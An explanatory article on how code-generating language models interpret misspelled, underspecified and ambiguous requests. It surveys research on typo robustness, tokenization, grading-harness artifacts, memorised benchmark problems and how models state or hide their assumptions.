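# How code-generating models interpret misspelled and underspecified requests

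## Misspellings, missing details and ambiguity in requests for code

Code-generating language models write computer programs from requests in ordinary language. People, including some who could not write the program themselves, use them to draw charts, analyse data and change existing software. Many requests are short, contain typing errors and give little detail about the result, so a model has to work out which words the user meant and then decide whatever the request leaves open. Both problems are older than language models. Engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and IBM were building statistical spelling correctors around 1990, and software engineers have long struggled with customers' vague requirements.

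Suppose someone uploads this small table and types "plto slaes by regoin".

| date | region | product | units | revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-11-14 | North | Lamp | 40 | 800 |
| 2026-01-08 | North | Desk | 6 | 1,800 |
| 2026-01-20 | South | Lamp | 90 | 1,800 |
| 2026-02-11 | South | Lamp | 20 | 400 |
| 2026-02-25 | West | Desk | 8 | 2,400 |

### Recovering the words

In "plto slaes by regoin", three of the four words have two neighbouring letters swapped, and most readers will see "plot sales by region" at once. Correcting it is slightly harder than it looks, because each misspelling is also one edit away from another English word: "plto" is "Pluto" without the u, "slaes" is "slates" without the t, and "regoin" is "rejoin" with a g in place of the j.

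Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, describe the classical method for choosing the intended word. Given a typed string x, it picks the word w with the highest value of P(x | w) × P(w), where P(x | w) is the chance that someone aiming for w would type x, and P(w) is the chance of w appearing there. In their example, "acress", if P(w) reflects only how common each word is, "across" narrowly beats "actress", by 2.8 to 2.7 on their scale. Once P(w) takes in the neighbouring words ("versatile" before, "whose" after), that factor alone favours "actress" by about 210 to 1. In the sales request, the context includes a table with a region column and a revenue column, which makes "slates" very unlikely. Jurafsky and Martin put the frequency of spelling errors at 1–2% when people carefully retype printed text and 10–15% in web queries, which a hurried chart request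 probably resembles more.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while the tokenizer splits a string outside the vocabulary into several. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is one token, but "develpoment" becomes four: "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". A small typo can therefore give the model quite different input, and *TokSuite* (2025) reports that typos tend to do more harm with tokenizers that keep whole words together than with those that use smaller pieces. The model has to learn in training that many token sequences stand for the same word, as *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) points out.

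In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) measured how well models handle typos. They gave models a dictionary definition such as "a young swan", asked for the word ("cygnet"), and kept only the items a model got right. They then inserted one stray letter or digit into the most important word of each definition. The smallest version of Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024, still answered 86% correctly, and the largest answered 95% correctly.

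The same team switched off the 0.5% of the network's neurons that responded most specifically to typos. The smallest model's score fell to 73% on misspelled definitions, and from 100% to 84% on clean ones. Switching off random neurons had little effect. These models seem to repair typos as part of processing any text, not in a separate stage, so the user has no list of corrections to inspect unless the model writes one.

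### Forty-eight charts

"Plot sales by region" contains no errors, but it could describe many different charts. "Sales" could mean units or revenue. The code could sum or average each region's rows, and it could include all dates or only 2026. The chart could use vertical bars, horizontal bars or dots, with the regions ordered alphabetically or from largest to smallest. These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 charts, and no two are the same for this table. There are more possibilities, since this count leaves out colours, titles, pie charts (which suit totals but not averages) and charts with a line for each region over time.

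Chart type and order mostly affect how easy the chart is to read. The other three choices change which region leads, though any of the resulting charts could be titled "Sales by region". South leads in units (110), North in total revenue (2,600), and West in average revenue per row (2,400). West also leads in total revenue if the chart covers only 2026.

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, propose a measure of how much a user would have to add, which they call "task specificity". In the simplest case, it is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs minus the logarithm of the number the user would accept. If the 48 charts are equally likely beforehand and the user would accept only one, the user has to supply log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits, of further information. Someone who doesn't mind which of the three chart types appears needs to supply only 4 bits. Wagner and colleagues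 also prove, under assumptions about how concise each language is, that past some level of specificity it takes longer to describe a result in ordinary language than to write it directly in a formal one.

Wagner and colleagues distinguish several reasons people leave details out. The user may already have revenue in mind and expect the reader to infer it. They may have no view on the order of the bars until they see the wrong one, may be trusting the model's judgment about chart type, or may not care. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, even where a reader could reasonably interpret the request in several ways. This makes omissions hard to catch. The model can't distinguish these cases from the wording alone, since the same words are missing in each.

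Models often guess unstated requirements correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and left some of them out of the instructions. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements but 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. When a developer released a new version of a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones, so a model that used to interpret "sales" as revenue may stop doing so after an update.

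### Three problems that can occur separately

A misspelling is a typing or spelling error that changes the letters of a request but not what the user meant. A request is underspecified if it leaves out information needed to determine a single result. A request is ambiguous if it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different results. "Plto slaes by regoin" has all three problems, but each can occur alone.

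"Retrun the sum of teh units column" contains two misspellings but has only one answer, 164. "Keep only the rows above the cutoff" is spelled correctly and is clear about what to do, but it doesn't give the cutoff, and nothing in the request or the table suggests possible values. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing details from long tasks, uses the word "underspecification" only for cases like this, where nobody can complete the task without the missing fact.

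A request can be ambiguous even when it leaves nothing out. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The database queries for the two readings differ only by one pair of brackets.

A misspelling can also create an ambiguity. Suppose the table had two more columns, "cost" and "count", and the user typed "plot cout by region". "Cout" is "cost" with one wrong letter or "count" with one letter missing, and the rest of the request fits both. Other misspellings produce a real word, such as "sales by data" for "sales by date", so a dictionary check misses them. Jurafsky and Martin cite studies that put such cases at 25–40% of spelling errors. In this example, a model can still infer "date" from the table, which has a date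 column and no data column.

The meaning of "ambiguity" varies considerably in the literature. Philosophers of language distinguish it from missing detail. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a speaker with three sisters who plans to visit "one of my sisters" leaves out which one, yet the phrase has a single clear meaning. Research on code is usually looser. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, count omitted details as one of four types of ambiguity, alongside unclear words, grammar and phrases. They add the useful condition that a request for code is ambiguous only if two plausible readings give different outputs for some input. "Filtered by a threshold" qualifies, because one program keeps the values above the threshold and another keeps those below. The percentages of "ambiguous" requests in different papers may therefore not measure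 the same thing.

### Assumptions, and four ways to reply

A language model writes a program one token at a time. It takes in the request, and usually the names of the table's columns, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For the sales request the result might be this line for pandas, a Python library for working with tables:

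```
df.groupby("region")["revenue"].sum().plot.bar()
```

After `["` the model had to continue with a column name, and Python has no way to leave open which kind of sales the user meant. The line settles all five open questions but shows only three of the answers: revenue, a sum and vertical bars. It covers all dates because it contains no filter, and the regions come out alphabetically because pandas sorts them that way by default. Models usually pick tokens partly by chance, so a second attempt might plot units instead. Yang, Hu and their co-authors found that models often produced incompatible programs for the same ambiguous request.

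Each of these is an assumption, meaning a choice the model makes that the request leaves open and that changes the result. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) gives a formal definition. Reading "cout" as "count" is an assumption, but reading "slaes" as "sales" is not, because only one word fits in this context.

The model can make a silent assumption, returning a chart of total revenue titled "Sales by region" without comment. Saparina and Lapata say models often do this. It can state the assumption by adding a sentence explaining that the bars show total revenue over all dates, so the user can correct it. It can ask a clarifying question first, such as whether "sales" means units or revenue. Or it can offer several labeled versions, here perhaps one chart of units and one of revenue.

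Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, argue that the best type of reply varies. Several versions are awkward on a small screen or read aloud, and some people dislike a long exchange, so the right choice depends on how much a question or a longer answer burdens the user. Their scheme has three options (guess, list several readings, ask) and doesn't separate a silent guess from a stated one. That distinction matters for code because someone who can't read the pandas line may have no way to find out what the bars measure unless the model states its guess. Saparina and Lapata cap their method at five readings and suggest that a question may suit cases with more. Users don't want 48 charts, so a model that offers versions would still have to decide which differences deserve a separate one.

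Some evidence on how models reply when details are missing comes from a related task, writing long reports based on literature searches. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for three research agents that do this work. They sorted the replies into those that asked a question, those that stated an assumption and those that showed no awareness of a gap. The last group was the largest for every agent. Surprisingly, in three of four conditions, replies with stated assumptions lost more quality than those that showed no awareness. Wen and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the agents may notice a gap mainly when the user's intention is hard to guess. A stated assumption can still be wrong, but it gives the user a chance to object, and scores for the first full answer don't measure that benefit.

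### What a passed test shows

Researchers usually judge generated code by running it on tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output. The pass rate, or pass@1, is the share of single attempts whose code passes. A pass is good evidence that the program runs and gives the expected output on the tested inputs. But the expected output is based on the evaluation's intended reading of the request, and a user who wrote the same words may have wanted something else. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) makes the point that code for a chart can look correct and still miss what the speaker had in mind.

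One of the tasks in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* asks for a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a program could drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 5, or it could keep one copy of each and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Many people mean the second result when they ask to remove duplicates, but a test written for the first would fail a program that returns it. Ambiguous wording also appears in benchmarks that weren't built to study it. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites an earlier finding by the developers of the repair tool SpecFix that 43.58% of benchmark descriptions contain ambiguity worth repairing.

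A pass rate can therefore mix programming skill with luck in guessing. If a model writes ten flawless programs for the sales request, seven using revenue and three using units, it scores 70% on a test that expects revenue and 30% on one that expects units. A weak test can hide differences in interpretation. If the test table has only one row per region, the sum equals the average, so a program that computes either one passes. Because the test runs only the code, a reply that states its assumption gets the same score as one that leaves it out.

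## Coding tasks with typing errors added

To measure how misspellings affect generated code, researchers add typos to the wording of tasks that already have tests, then run the tests again. The intended program stays the same, so any change in the pass rate should come from the typos. In a small 2026 experiment with Anthropic's Claude models, however, the most striking change came from the grading.

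### A score that rose with the typos

The experimenters used BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks that use many software libraries. They raised the typo rate in steps to 16% and put the human rate at about 3%. The rate appears to be a share of characters, so the share of words with errors is much higher. In their 24-word sample text, two words contain an error at 2% and twelve do at 16%, where the text opens "Thhe qucuk brown fox jjmuups over the azy dog". Typos at up to roughly the human rate made little difference to most models.

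At a typing-error rate of 16%, the accuracy of Opus, the larger of the two main models, had fallen by 9%, while that of Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, had apparently risen by 22%.

The experimenters first wondered whether garbled text made Haiku try harder. Some evidence suggests that students remember more from a font that is hard to read, perhaps because they have to put in more effort. With the models' extended reasoning switched off, the experimenters used reply length as a rough measure of effort. Replies from both models got shorter as the typos increased, whereas more effort should have made them longer.

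Adding typos to BigCodeBench improved the scores of Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not those of other small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. On two other difficult benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning problems) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions), typos lowered Haiku's scores, as one would expect.

The experimenters found the cause in the logs. Haiku and Opus often answered a single task with several separate blocks of code, but as the typos increased, Haiku switched to a single block about 20% of the time. The grading harness, the software that extracts, runs and scores the code in a reply, took only the last block. It would therefore fail a reply that gave a correct function and then a separate block showing how to call it. Single-block replies avoided this problem, and the improvement disappeared once the experimenters graded every block. The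 switch to single blocks probably also explains the shorter replies, since one block usually takes less space than several.

Adjusting the harness alone raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a bigger difference than typos usually make in the experiments below. The experimenters wrote their own harness because they couldn't use the existing ones with altered prompts, but those also have to choose which code block to grade. BigCodeBench's official code takes the longest block of valid Python, and a popular alternative takes the first. If a harness grades every block and one correct block is enough to pass, a model that writes three versions gets three chances, while the user still has to work out which version to run. The 9% fall for Opus should be treated with some caution because Opus also often wrote several blocks.

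### How a model recovers a misspelled word

Haiku could still solve many of these tasks with typing errors in half the words, so it must have some way to recover the intended word from the typed letters. A typo changes a word's letters and often how the word is split into tokens. In an example from Tsuji and colleagues, "young" is one token, but "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg".

To separate these two effects, Tsuji's team also gave the models correctly spelled words split into unusual pieces, such as "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron by subtracting its activity on the normal or split text, whichever was higher, from its activity on the misspelled text, and called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". In the Gemma 2 models, many of these were in the early layers, where earlier research suggests that a network joins tokens into words. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, more were in the late layers.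 All three families also had many in the middle layers, which seem to use the wider context.

The team looked for "typo heads" in a similar way. Attention heads are the parts of a network that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The heads that reacted most distinctively to typos spread their attention more widely over the prompt, which makes sense if the model identifies a misspelled word from the words around it.

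The table gives the percentage of words that Gemma 2 identified correctly from a definition, with and without one typo. It adds the largest model and the attention heads to the previous section's results, which came from switching off the smallest model's typo neurons.

| Parts switched off | Smallest model, clean | Smallest model, typo | Largest model, clean | Largest model, typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
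| None | 100 | 86 | 100 | 95 |
| Typo neurons | 84 | 73 | 96 | 91 |
| Random neurons | 98 | 87 | 98 | 94 |
| Typo heads | 81 | 75 | 69 | 67 |
| Random heads | 87 | 80 | 35 | 33 |

The largest model depended much less on its typo neurons than the smallest did. Without them, its score fell by only 4 points on both clean and misspelled definitions.

The results for heads are harder to interpret. In the largest model, switching off 22 random heads did much more harm than switching off the 22 typo heads. In the smallest, switching off the typo heads did slightly more harm, but there were only three of them. The team ran each experiment once, so the results may depend a lot on which heads the random selection included.

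A more basic problem, which Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method finds neurons and attention heads that respond to typos but can't distinguish the ones that repair a typo from the ones that the typo damages. In the two larger Gemma models, more of the typo neurons were in the early layers when the model got the answer wrong than when it got it right, so some of that activity may result from the model failing to interpret the typo.

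Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, isolated the effect of how a prompt is split into tokens by changing the split without changing any letters. They followed OLMo 2, an open model, through its training, using prompts from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. As training went on, the model's internal representations of the resplit prompts moved closer to those of the normal prompts in every layer they examined except the last. The same happened with prompts containing typos. Models seem to develop this tolerance gradually through ordinary training.

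The trained model's tolerance is incomplete, though. It solved some HumanEval tasks only when the prompt was split in an unusual way. A typo could therefore turn a failure into a pass, or the reverse, even if the model understood every word. The result for one task with one typo is weak evidence about comprehension, and averages over many tasks are more informative.

### The average cost of a typo

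Early robustness tests often scrambled letters at random. For *NLPerturbator* (2024), Chen, Li and colleagues asked 52 people who used language models for coding which variations they thought would really occur. Most expected slips onto a neighbouring key, missing letters and swapped adjacent letters, but not thoroughly scrambled words. The final set of 18 kinds of variation, which also included synonyms and rephrased sentences, lowered the pass rates of six code models by about 5–6% on average and by 21.2% in the worst case. One of those models, StarCoder, stopped ignoring letter case when the word "it" appeared twice in a row. All six models are now very old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

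*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest recent test, which covers 18 open models and 12 languages but no coding tasks. Its typo generator, MulTypo, is built around the keyboard layout of each language. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring one, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. Longer words get more typos. A 10% rate here means one typo for every ten words, which would be closer to 2% on the scale of the Claude experiment, so the same reported rate may mean very different text in different papers.

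At a 10% error rate, scores fell by between 3.7% and 9.9%, depending on the model. Larger models lost less in two of the three families. The loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model to 3.7% for the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% in the OLMo family. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. The errors had fairly little effect on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but more on mathematical word problems. Writing code is more like solving word problems, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. It may therefore suffer similarly, but these tests did not measure that.

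The effect of typos also depended on the language of the request. Gemma's average score rose 2% with typos in English, presumably by chance, but fell 11.9% with typos in Russian. Qwen's score fell 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Nearly all the coding experiments use English, so they may understate the problem for people who write requests in other languages.

How much typos lower a model's score depends heavily on the kind of typo. On mathematical word problems, a small Gemma model scored 53.8% with MulTypo's keyboard-based errors at the 10% rate and 46.9% with the same types of error made without regard to the keyboard. At the 70% rate, the scores were 38.8% and 12.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have seen many realistic typos in their training data. If so, tests that insert random letters make models look more fragile than they are with real users.

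*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that keyboard typos lowered the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on general benchmarks by 9.3 points in its standard mode and 14.7 points with extended reasoning. The paper's explanation is that a long chain of reasoning can carry an early misreading forward. The experiment is worth repeating on code, where an agent may discover a misreading by running its program.

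Models may tolerate smaller errors in descriptions of difficult tasks than in descriptions of easy ones. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, estimated the smallest change to a task description that makes a model's code wrong. This change was smaller for more complex tasks and for advanced topics such as multi-threading, where a program does several things at once. The models they tested, including Codex and Llama 2, are several generations old. None of these experiments tests how the strongest models of late 2026 handle ordinary typos in coding requests. Those models are probably more tolerant, but how much more is unclear.

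### The same task, a different program

A pass rate does not reflect changes to a program that still passes its tests. In *Code Roulette*, Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2026) measured how much the programs themselves changed. They gave four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, the original and altered versions of 62 tasks and compared the structure of the resulting programs on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). They did not check whether the programs were correct.

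Similarity dropped quickly as more letters were replaced with neighbouring keys, and levelled off at about 0.3 once 60% of the letters had changed, by which point the prompt was unreadable. Synonyms and paraphrases had a much weaker effect. Unlike a typo, a synonym usually leaves a familiar word in the prompt.

The models did not always produce the same program from the same unaltered prompt, even though the researchers had set them to minimise randomness. For tasks the researchers had written themselves, two such programs had a similarity of only about 0.7. Altering 10% of the prompt lowered the similarity to below 0.5. Part of the apparent sensitivity to typos is therefore variation that a user would see anyway by submitting the same prompt twice.

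Typing errors changed the generated code least on familiar tasks. Paleyes and colleagues used old problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and LeetCode problems from March 2025, too recent to be in the models' training data. Similarity fell further on the newer problems. A model can recognise a problem it has seen many times from fragments, so results on older benchmarks probably overstate how well models read misspelled requests. The code changed most on the team's own tasks, but these were also deliberately open-ended, with many acceptable programs, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason. A hurried request for a chart of someone's own sales data is also both unfamiliar and open-ended.

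Small changes to a prompt can affect the security of the generated code. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy tested this in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026), using three open coding models and five programming languages. Changing one character in the prompt sometimes turned secure code into insecure code. Most changes did not do this, and a few made the code safer, but more made it less safe. The changes used random letters, so they were harsher than typical typing errors. In a supplementary test, a model with 120 billion parameters was more easily affected than one with 3 billion.

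*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write less secure code when a harmless request is poorly formulated, and that this trend held when the wording changed slightly. This suggests that a careful request improves the odds of secure code but does not guarantee it. The code still needs a security check, because insecure code can do what the user asked and pass an ordinary test.

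### Names and numbers

Most of these experiments add typos to ordinary words, which the model can restore from context. In a request for code, though, some strings must exactly match something outside the request. If a user types "regoin", the model should correct it when the table has a "region" column but keep it when the column name is itself misspelled, because `df["region"]` would then fail. The same applies to a file called "slaes.csv". A model that can inspect the table or folder therefore has a large advantage over one that sees only the message.

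A model can also get a name wrong when nobody has made a typo. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) describes a system that turns astronomers' questions into database queries. In one example, the model made a sensible guess and wrote "distance" for a column named "dist". Preferring normal words helps with typos like "slaes", but here it produced a column name that doesn't exist. Checking names against a dictionary doesn't solve this, because many valid names, codes and company terms aren't in dictionaries, as *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) points out.

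Models may also fail to notice a misspelled name. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested whether 20 models could find 12 errors planted in a spreadsheet. The best found all 12 and the weakest found two. Many models overlooked "Decemeber" and the column header "Distrubtion", although advanced ones were generally good at spotting faulty formulas. Reading "Distrubtion" as "distribution" is harmless in a summary but breaks code that refers to the column by name.

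Many of the models also missed a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. Typing errors in numbers are the hardest to catch, because a wrong number is usually still a valid number and gives the model little sign of a mistake. If the user of the sales table in the previous section means to type "plot revenue by region since 2026" but types 2025, the code still runs, but the chart includes North's sale from November 2025 and shows North as the leading region instead of West.

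Typo experiments tend to leave numbers unaltered on purpose. MulTypo does this whether they appear as digits or as words. So does *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), which tested six kinds of keyboard error on five open models and included HumanEval among its benchmarks. This is reasonable, because altering a number in a problem can change the correct answer, and the score would no longer measure tolerance of typos. But the modest losses in these papers are therefore little evidence of how models handle typos in requests full of dates, thresholds and column names.

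The closest evidence on recent models comes from tests of agents, which work in several steps and use software tools. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on office work and on tasks involving many tools. In each run they removed, added or falsified one piece of information. Some of the edits resembled typos, such as adding a hyphen to a tool's name or changing its capitals without changing the tool. On the office tasks, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5% to 80.6% and that of Claude Opus 5 from 81.0% to 68.2%. Those averages cover twelve kinds of change, most of them unrelated to spelling, so they don't show how much a typo alone lowers performance.

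When a tool's advertised name or interface was wrong, agents sometimes recovered by guessing repeatedly, which used considerable resources. Rewriting a tool's description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. Xu and colleagues point out that a false description produces no error message, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood. They also examined 30 runs across 13 tasks in which one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed after a change but had succeeded without it. The model usually accepted the altered information and often carried the error through its later steps without checking it.

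## Programming problems with words deleted or reversed

Deleting or replacing a word, unlike mistyping it, can change what the user is asking for. A model that reads "slaes" as "sales" should still respond differently when "smallest" replaces "largest" in a problem. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) tested how well models make this distinction.

### Fifty problems, edited step by step

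They drew 50 problems at random from the 2,869 that Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected from LeetCode in *LeetCodeDataset*. Each problem has a description, a function heading for the model to complete, and tests (more than 100 on average). One problem in the collection is to find the number missing from an arithmetic progression (9, if the list is 5, 7, 11, 13). Its heading is `def missingNumber(self, arr: List[int]) -> int`. The heading alone shows that the function takes a list of whole numbers and returns a missing one, but not what pattern the numbers follow.

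Ismailov and Asanova removed the worked examples and the limits on input size from each problem description, then edited it up to ten times in a row. The three kinds of edit were deleting about a tenth of the words, changing a key word (such as "max" to "min"), and replacing a common noun with obscure jargon. They tested every version with both the original function name and the uninformative name "solved". Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced 11,853 answers in total. To save money, the three reasoning models received only the jargon and changed-word versions with the name "solved", so the deletion results come from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

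The table gives the percentage of programs that passed the tests for the original, unedited problem.

| Edit | Function name kept | Function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 85 | 65 |
| Common noun replaced with jargon | 56 | 46 |
| Key word changed | 46 | 34 |

Deleting words had almost no effect when the name was kept. The models failed 8–15% of the problems before any edits, so a pass rate of 85% is close to their original rate. Hiding the name lowered the pass rate by 10 to 20 points.

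*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, an April 2026 study of ten models, also found that names matter, though less consistently. On HumanEval, rewording the description left Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate almost unchanged (95.7% before, 96.3% after), but using vaguer names as well lowered it to 89.0%. GPT-5 mini's pass rate fell more from the rewording than from the renaming, and two older models did slightly better after the renaming.

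Relying on a descriptive name is not a fault in itself, since a human programmer would do the same. It becomes a problem when the name and the description disagree, for example because someone has edited only one of them.

### How much of the description was left

The paper describes the deletions in two incompatible ways. According to its summary, the models lose 90% of the prompt, which fits deleting 10% of the original words at each step. But in the methods section, each step deletes 10% of the *remaining* words. That would leave about 35% of the words (0.9¹⁰) after ten steps, and deleting 90% would take 22 steps.

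The results fit the first rule better. With the name hidden, the pass rate fell by 1–4 points per step for seven steps and then collapsed. If each step deletes a tenth of the original words, 30% remain after seven steps and none after ten, so a late collapse would be expected. Under the other rule, each step deletes fewer words than the last, and the final three steps would only reduce the text from 48% to 35% of its original length. The models therefore probably did lose 90% of the description.

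The 85% and 65% appear to be averages over all the steps, though, not pass rates at 90% deletion. This makes little difference when the name is kept, because every model stayed at or above 80% throughout. With the name hidden, pass rates collapsed, so the rate at 90% deletion was probably well below 65%.

### From characters to morphemes

LeetCode problem 434 asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is "a contiguous sequence of non-space characters". In the jargon versions, "characters" became "scalars", then "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes", the smallest meaningful parts of words. All six models kept writing the same program, which splits the text at spaces and counts the pieces. It passed the original tests every time.

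Ismailov and Asanova count this as a failure to adapt, but the old program is arguably still right. "Unhappy dogs" has four morphemes (un, happy, dog, s), but they form two unbroken runs separated by a space, so the answer is 2 under either wording. The two versions differ only in odd cases, such as a dash alone between spaces, which is a character but not a morpheme. The best reply would probably be the same program with a note that "morphemes" is a strange word here and that the code splits at spaces. Such a note couldn't have improved the score, because the task was to write code and only the code was scored.

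The word did appear in one reasoning model's working notes, in the phrase "non-space characters (morphemes)", which equates the two terms. Such notes don't reliably show what the code does. In the jargon experiment, more than half of the explanations that changed noticeably came with a program that still passed the original tests.

### What a failed test means after a reversal

Xia and colleagues produced the expected outputs by running a correct solution to each original problem. If an edit changes "largest" to "smallest", a program that ignores the edit passes the tests, while a program that correctly returns the smallest number fails, as does one with a bug. The paper reports that 54% of programs reacted to the changed word, but this figure is the share that failed. It counts both correct adaptations and errors, including errors on the 8–15% of problems that the models couldn't solve in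 their original form.

Some of the 46% that passed may also have been correct. Claude Sonnet 4 made the edits, following instructions to change one word so that the question was subtly different. The instructions didn't mention reversals. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited problems may still have been compatible with the original tests. The edits also accumulated, so the 54% covers prompts with one to ten changed words and doesn't measure how often a model notices a single reversal.

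The scoring also complicates the comparison between reasoning models and their standard counterparts. On the jargon versions, the reasoning models passed the original tests 4 points more often. The paper interprets this as lower sensitivity to the edits, but the reasoning models may have made fewer mistakes on problems whose answer had not really changed.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, avoided most of these difficulties by giving each altered problem its own tests. They changed one piece of logic in the reference solution, wrote a matching description and checked that the difficulty was similar. As a control, they reworded the original descriptions without changing the meaning. They measured the relative drop in pass rate, 1 − (pass rate on the new version ÷ pass rate on the original).

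| Benchmark | Reworded, same meaning | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (simple Python tasks) | 0% | 12% |
| BigCodeBench (harder tasks) | 5% | 46% |

Llama 3.1 70B's score didn't drop on the altered MBPP+ problems, but it fell from 42% to about 26% on BigCodeBench. Models of that generation could evidently follow a changed requirement in a simple task, but often failed to in a complex one. Llama's answers to the altered BigCodeBench problems had an average similarity of only 0.24 to the original solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues regard a large drop in score with low similarity as more typical of a general failure to cope with the new task than of a return to the old solution.

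### Memory and inference

Ismailov and Asanova favour the explanation that a model matches whatever is left of the prompt to a familiar problem and reproduces the familiar solution. The models had plenty of opportunity to learn these problems, as about 73% of the collection dates from before 2023.

The clearest evidence for this mechanism comes from *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022), in which Karmakar, Prenner and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. They gave it only the opening sentence of 88 problems whose openings didn't state a task, and it solved 33 of them. One opening only mentioned a spreadsheet of students' IDs, marks, classes and names, yet Codex calculated the average mark, as the full problem required, and read the data in exactly the required format. When the researchers changed the task in 20 problems, for example from the sum of a set to its product, Codex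 failed 17, often by giving the solution to the original.

More recent evidence is suggestive but weaker. *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems* (Jo, Engelmann and Choi, 2025) found that GPT-4o did better on older LeetCode problems of medium and high difficulty than on newer ones. When one keyword was replaced with a synonym, GPT-4o also solved only 93% of the problems it had solved before. Because those problems were selected for its earlier success, some of the failures may be ordinary variation between two attempts.

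Models can sometimes fill in missing text without having memorised it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) popularised a test that gives a model the first part of a problem, often 60%, and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) ran this test with seven models on problems from a 2026 mathematics contest held after all of them had been released. Given 80% of the text, the models completed 6% of the problems word for word, mostly because so little was missing. Many such problems end with a stock phrase like "Find m+n". When 40% or more was missing, the models completed none of these problems word for word, so long verbatim completions remain good evidence of memorisation.

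A model can also infer a missing requirement from the rest of the prompt. In one problem from the April 2026 study, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of n "distinct positive integers" in which no two different elements add up to k. The edited version omits "distinct positive" but keeps an example in which n is 5, k is 4 and the answer is 18 (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6). If repeats were allowed, five 1s would give a sum of 5, so a careful reader can recover the deleted words from the example.

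Inference from the remaining words and recall of problems seen before probably both contribute to the high pass rates after deletion. Inference may be enough when half the description is left, but a model that writes a program for arithmetic progressions from only a heading like `missingNumber` has almost certainly seen the problem, since the heading doesn't mention them.

Solving the well-known version of an altered problem is a fault only if the user changed the wording deliberately, because a user who pasted a damaged copy wants the well-known solution. The model may be unable to distinguish these cases, but it can include a note identifying which version it solved.

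### When removing a requirement helped

The April 2026 study removed a single requirement from each problem and ran the programs on the original tests. On HumanEval, whose descriptions are short, the average pass rate fell by 11.8 points. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, it fell by only 0.9 points. Those problems come with input limits, format rules and worked examples, which often repeat information from the description. The small average loss is the net result of many changes in both directions. For Claude Sonnet 4, removing a requirement broke 69 solutions and fixed 54.

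In one of the fixed cases, the task was to find the shortest journey that visits every city in a road network. The shortest journey uses every road twice, except those on the longest route between two cities, which it uses once. In the example, the roads have a total length of 9 and the longest route is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. Given the full description, the model subtracted the longest single road, 4, and got 14. Without the line limiting road lengths to a billion, it used the correct method. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* suggests that the limit triggered a memorised shortcut that didn't fit the problem.

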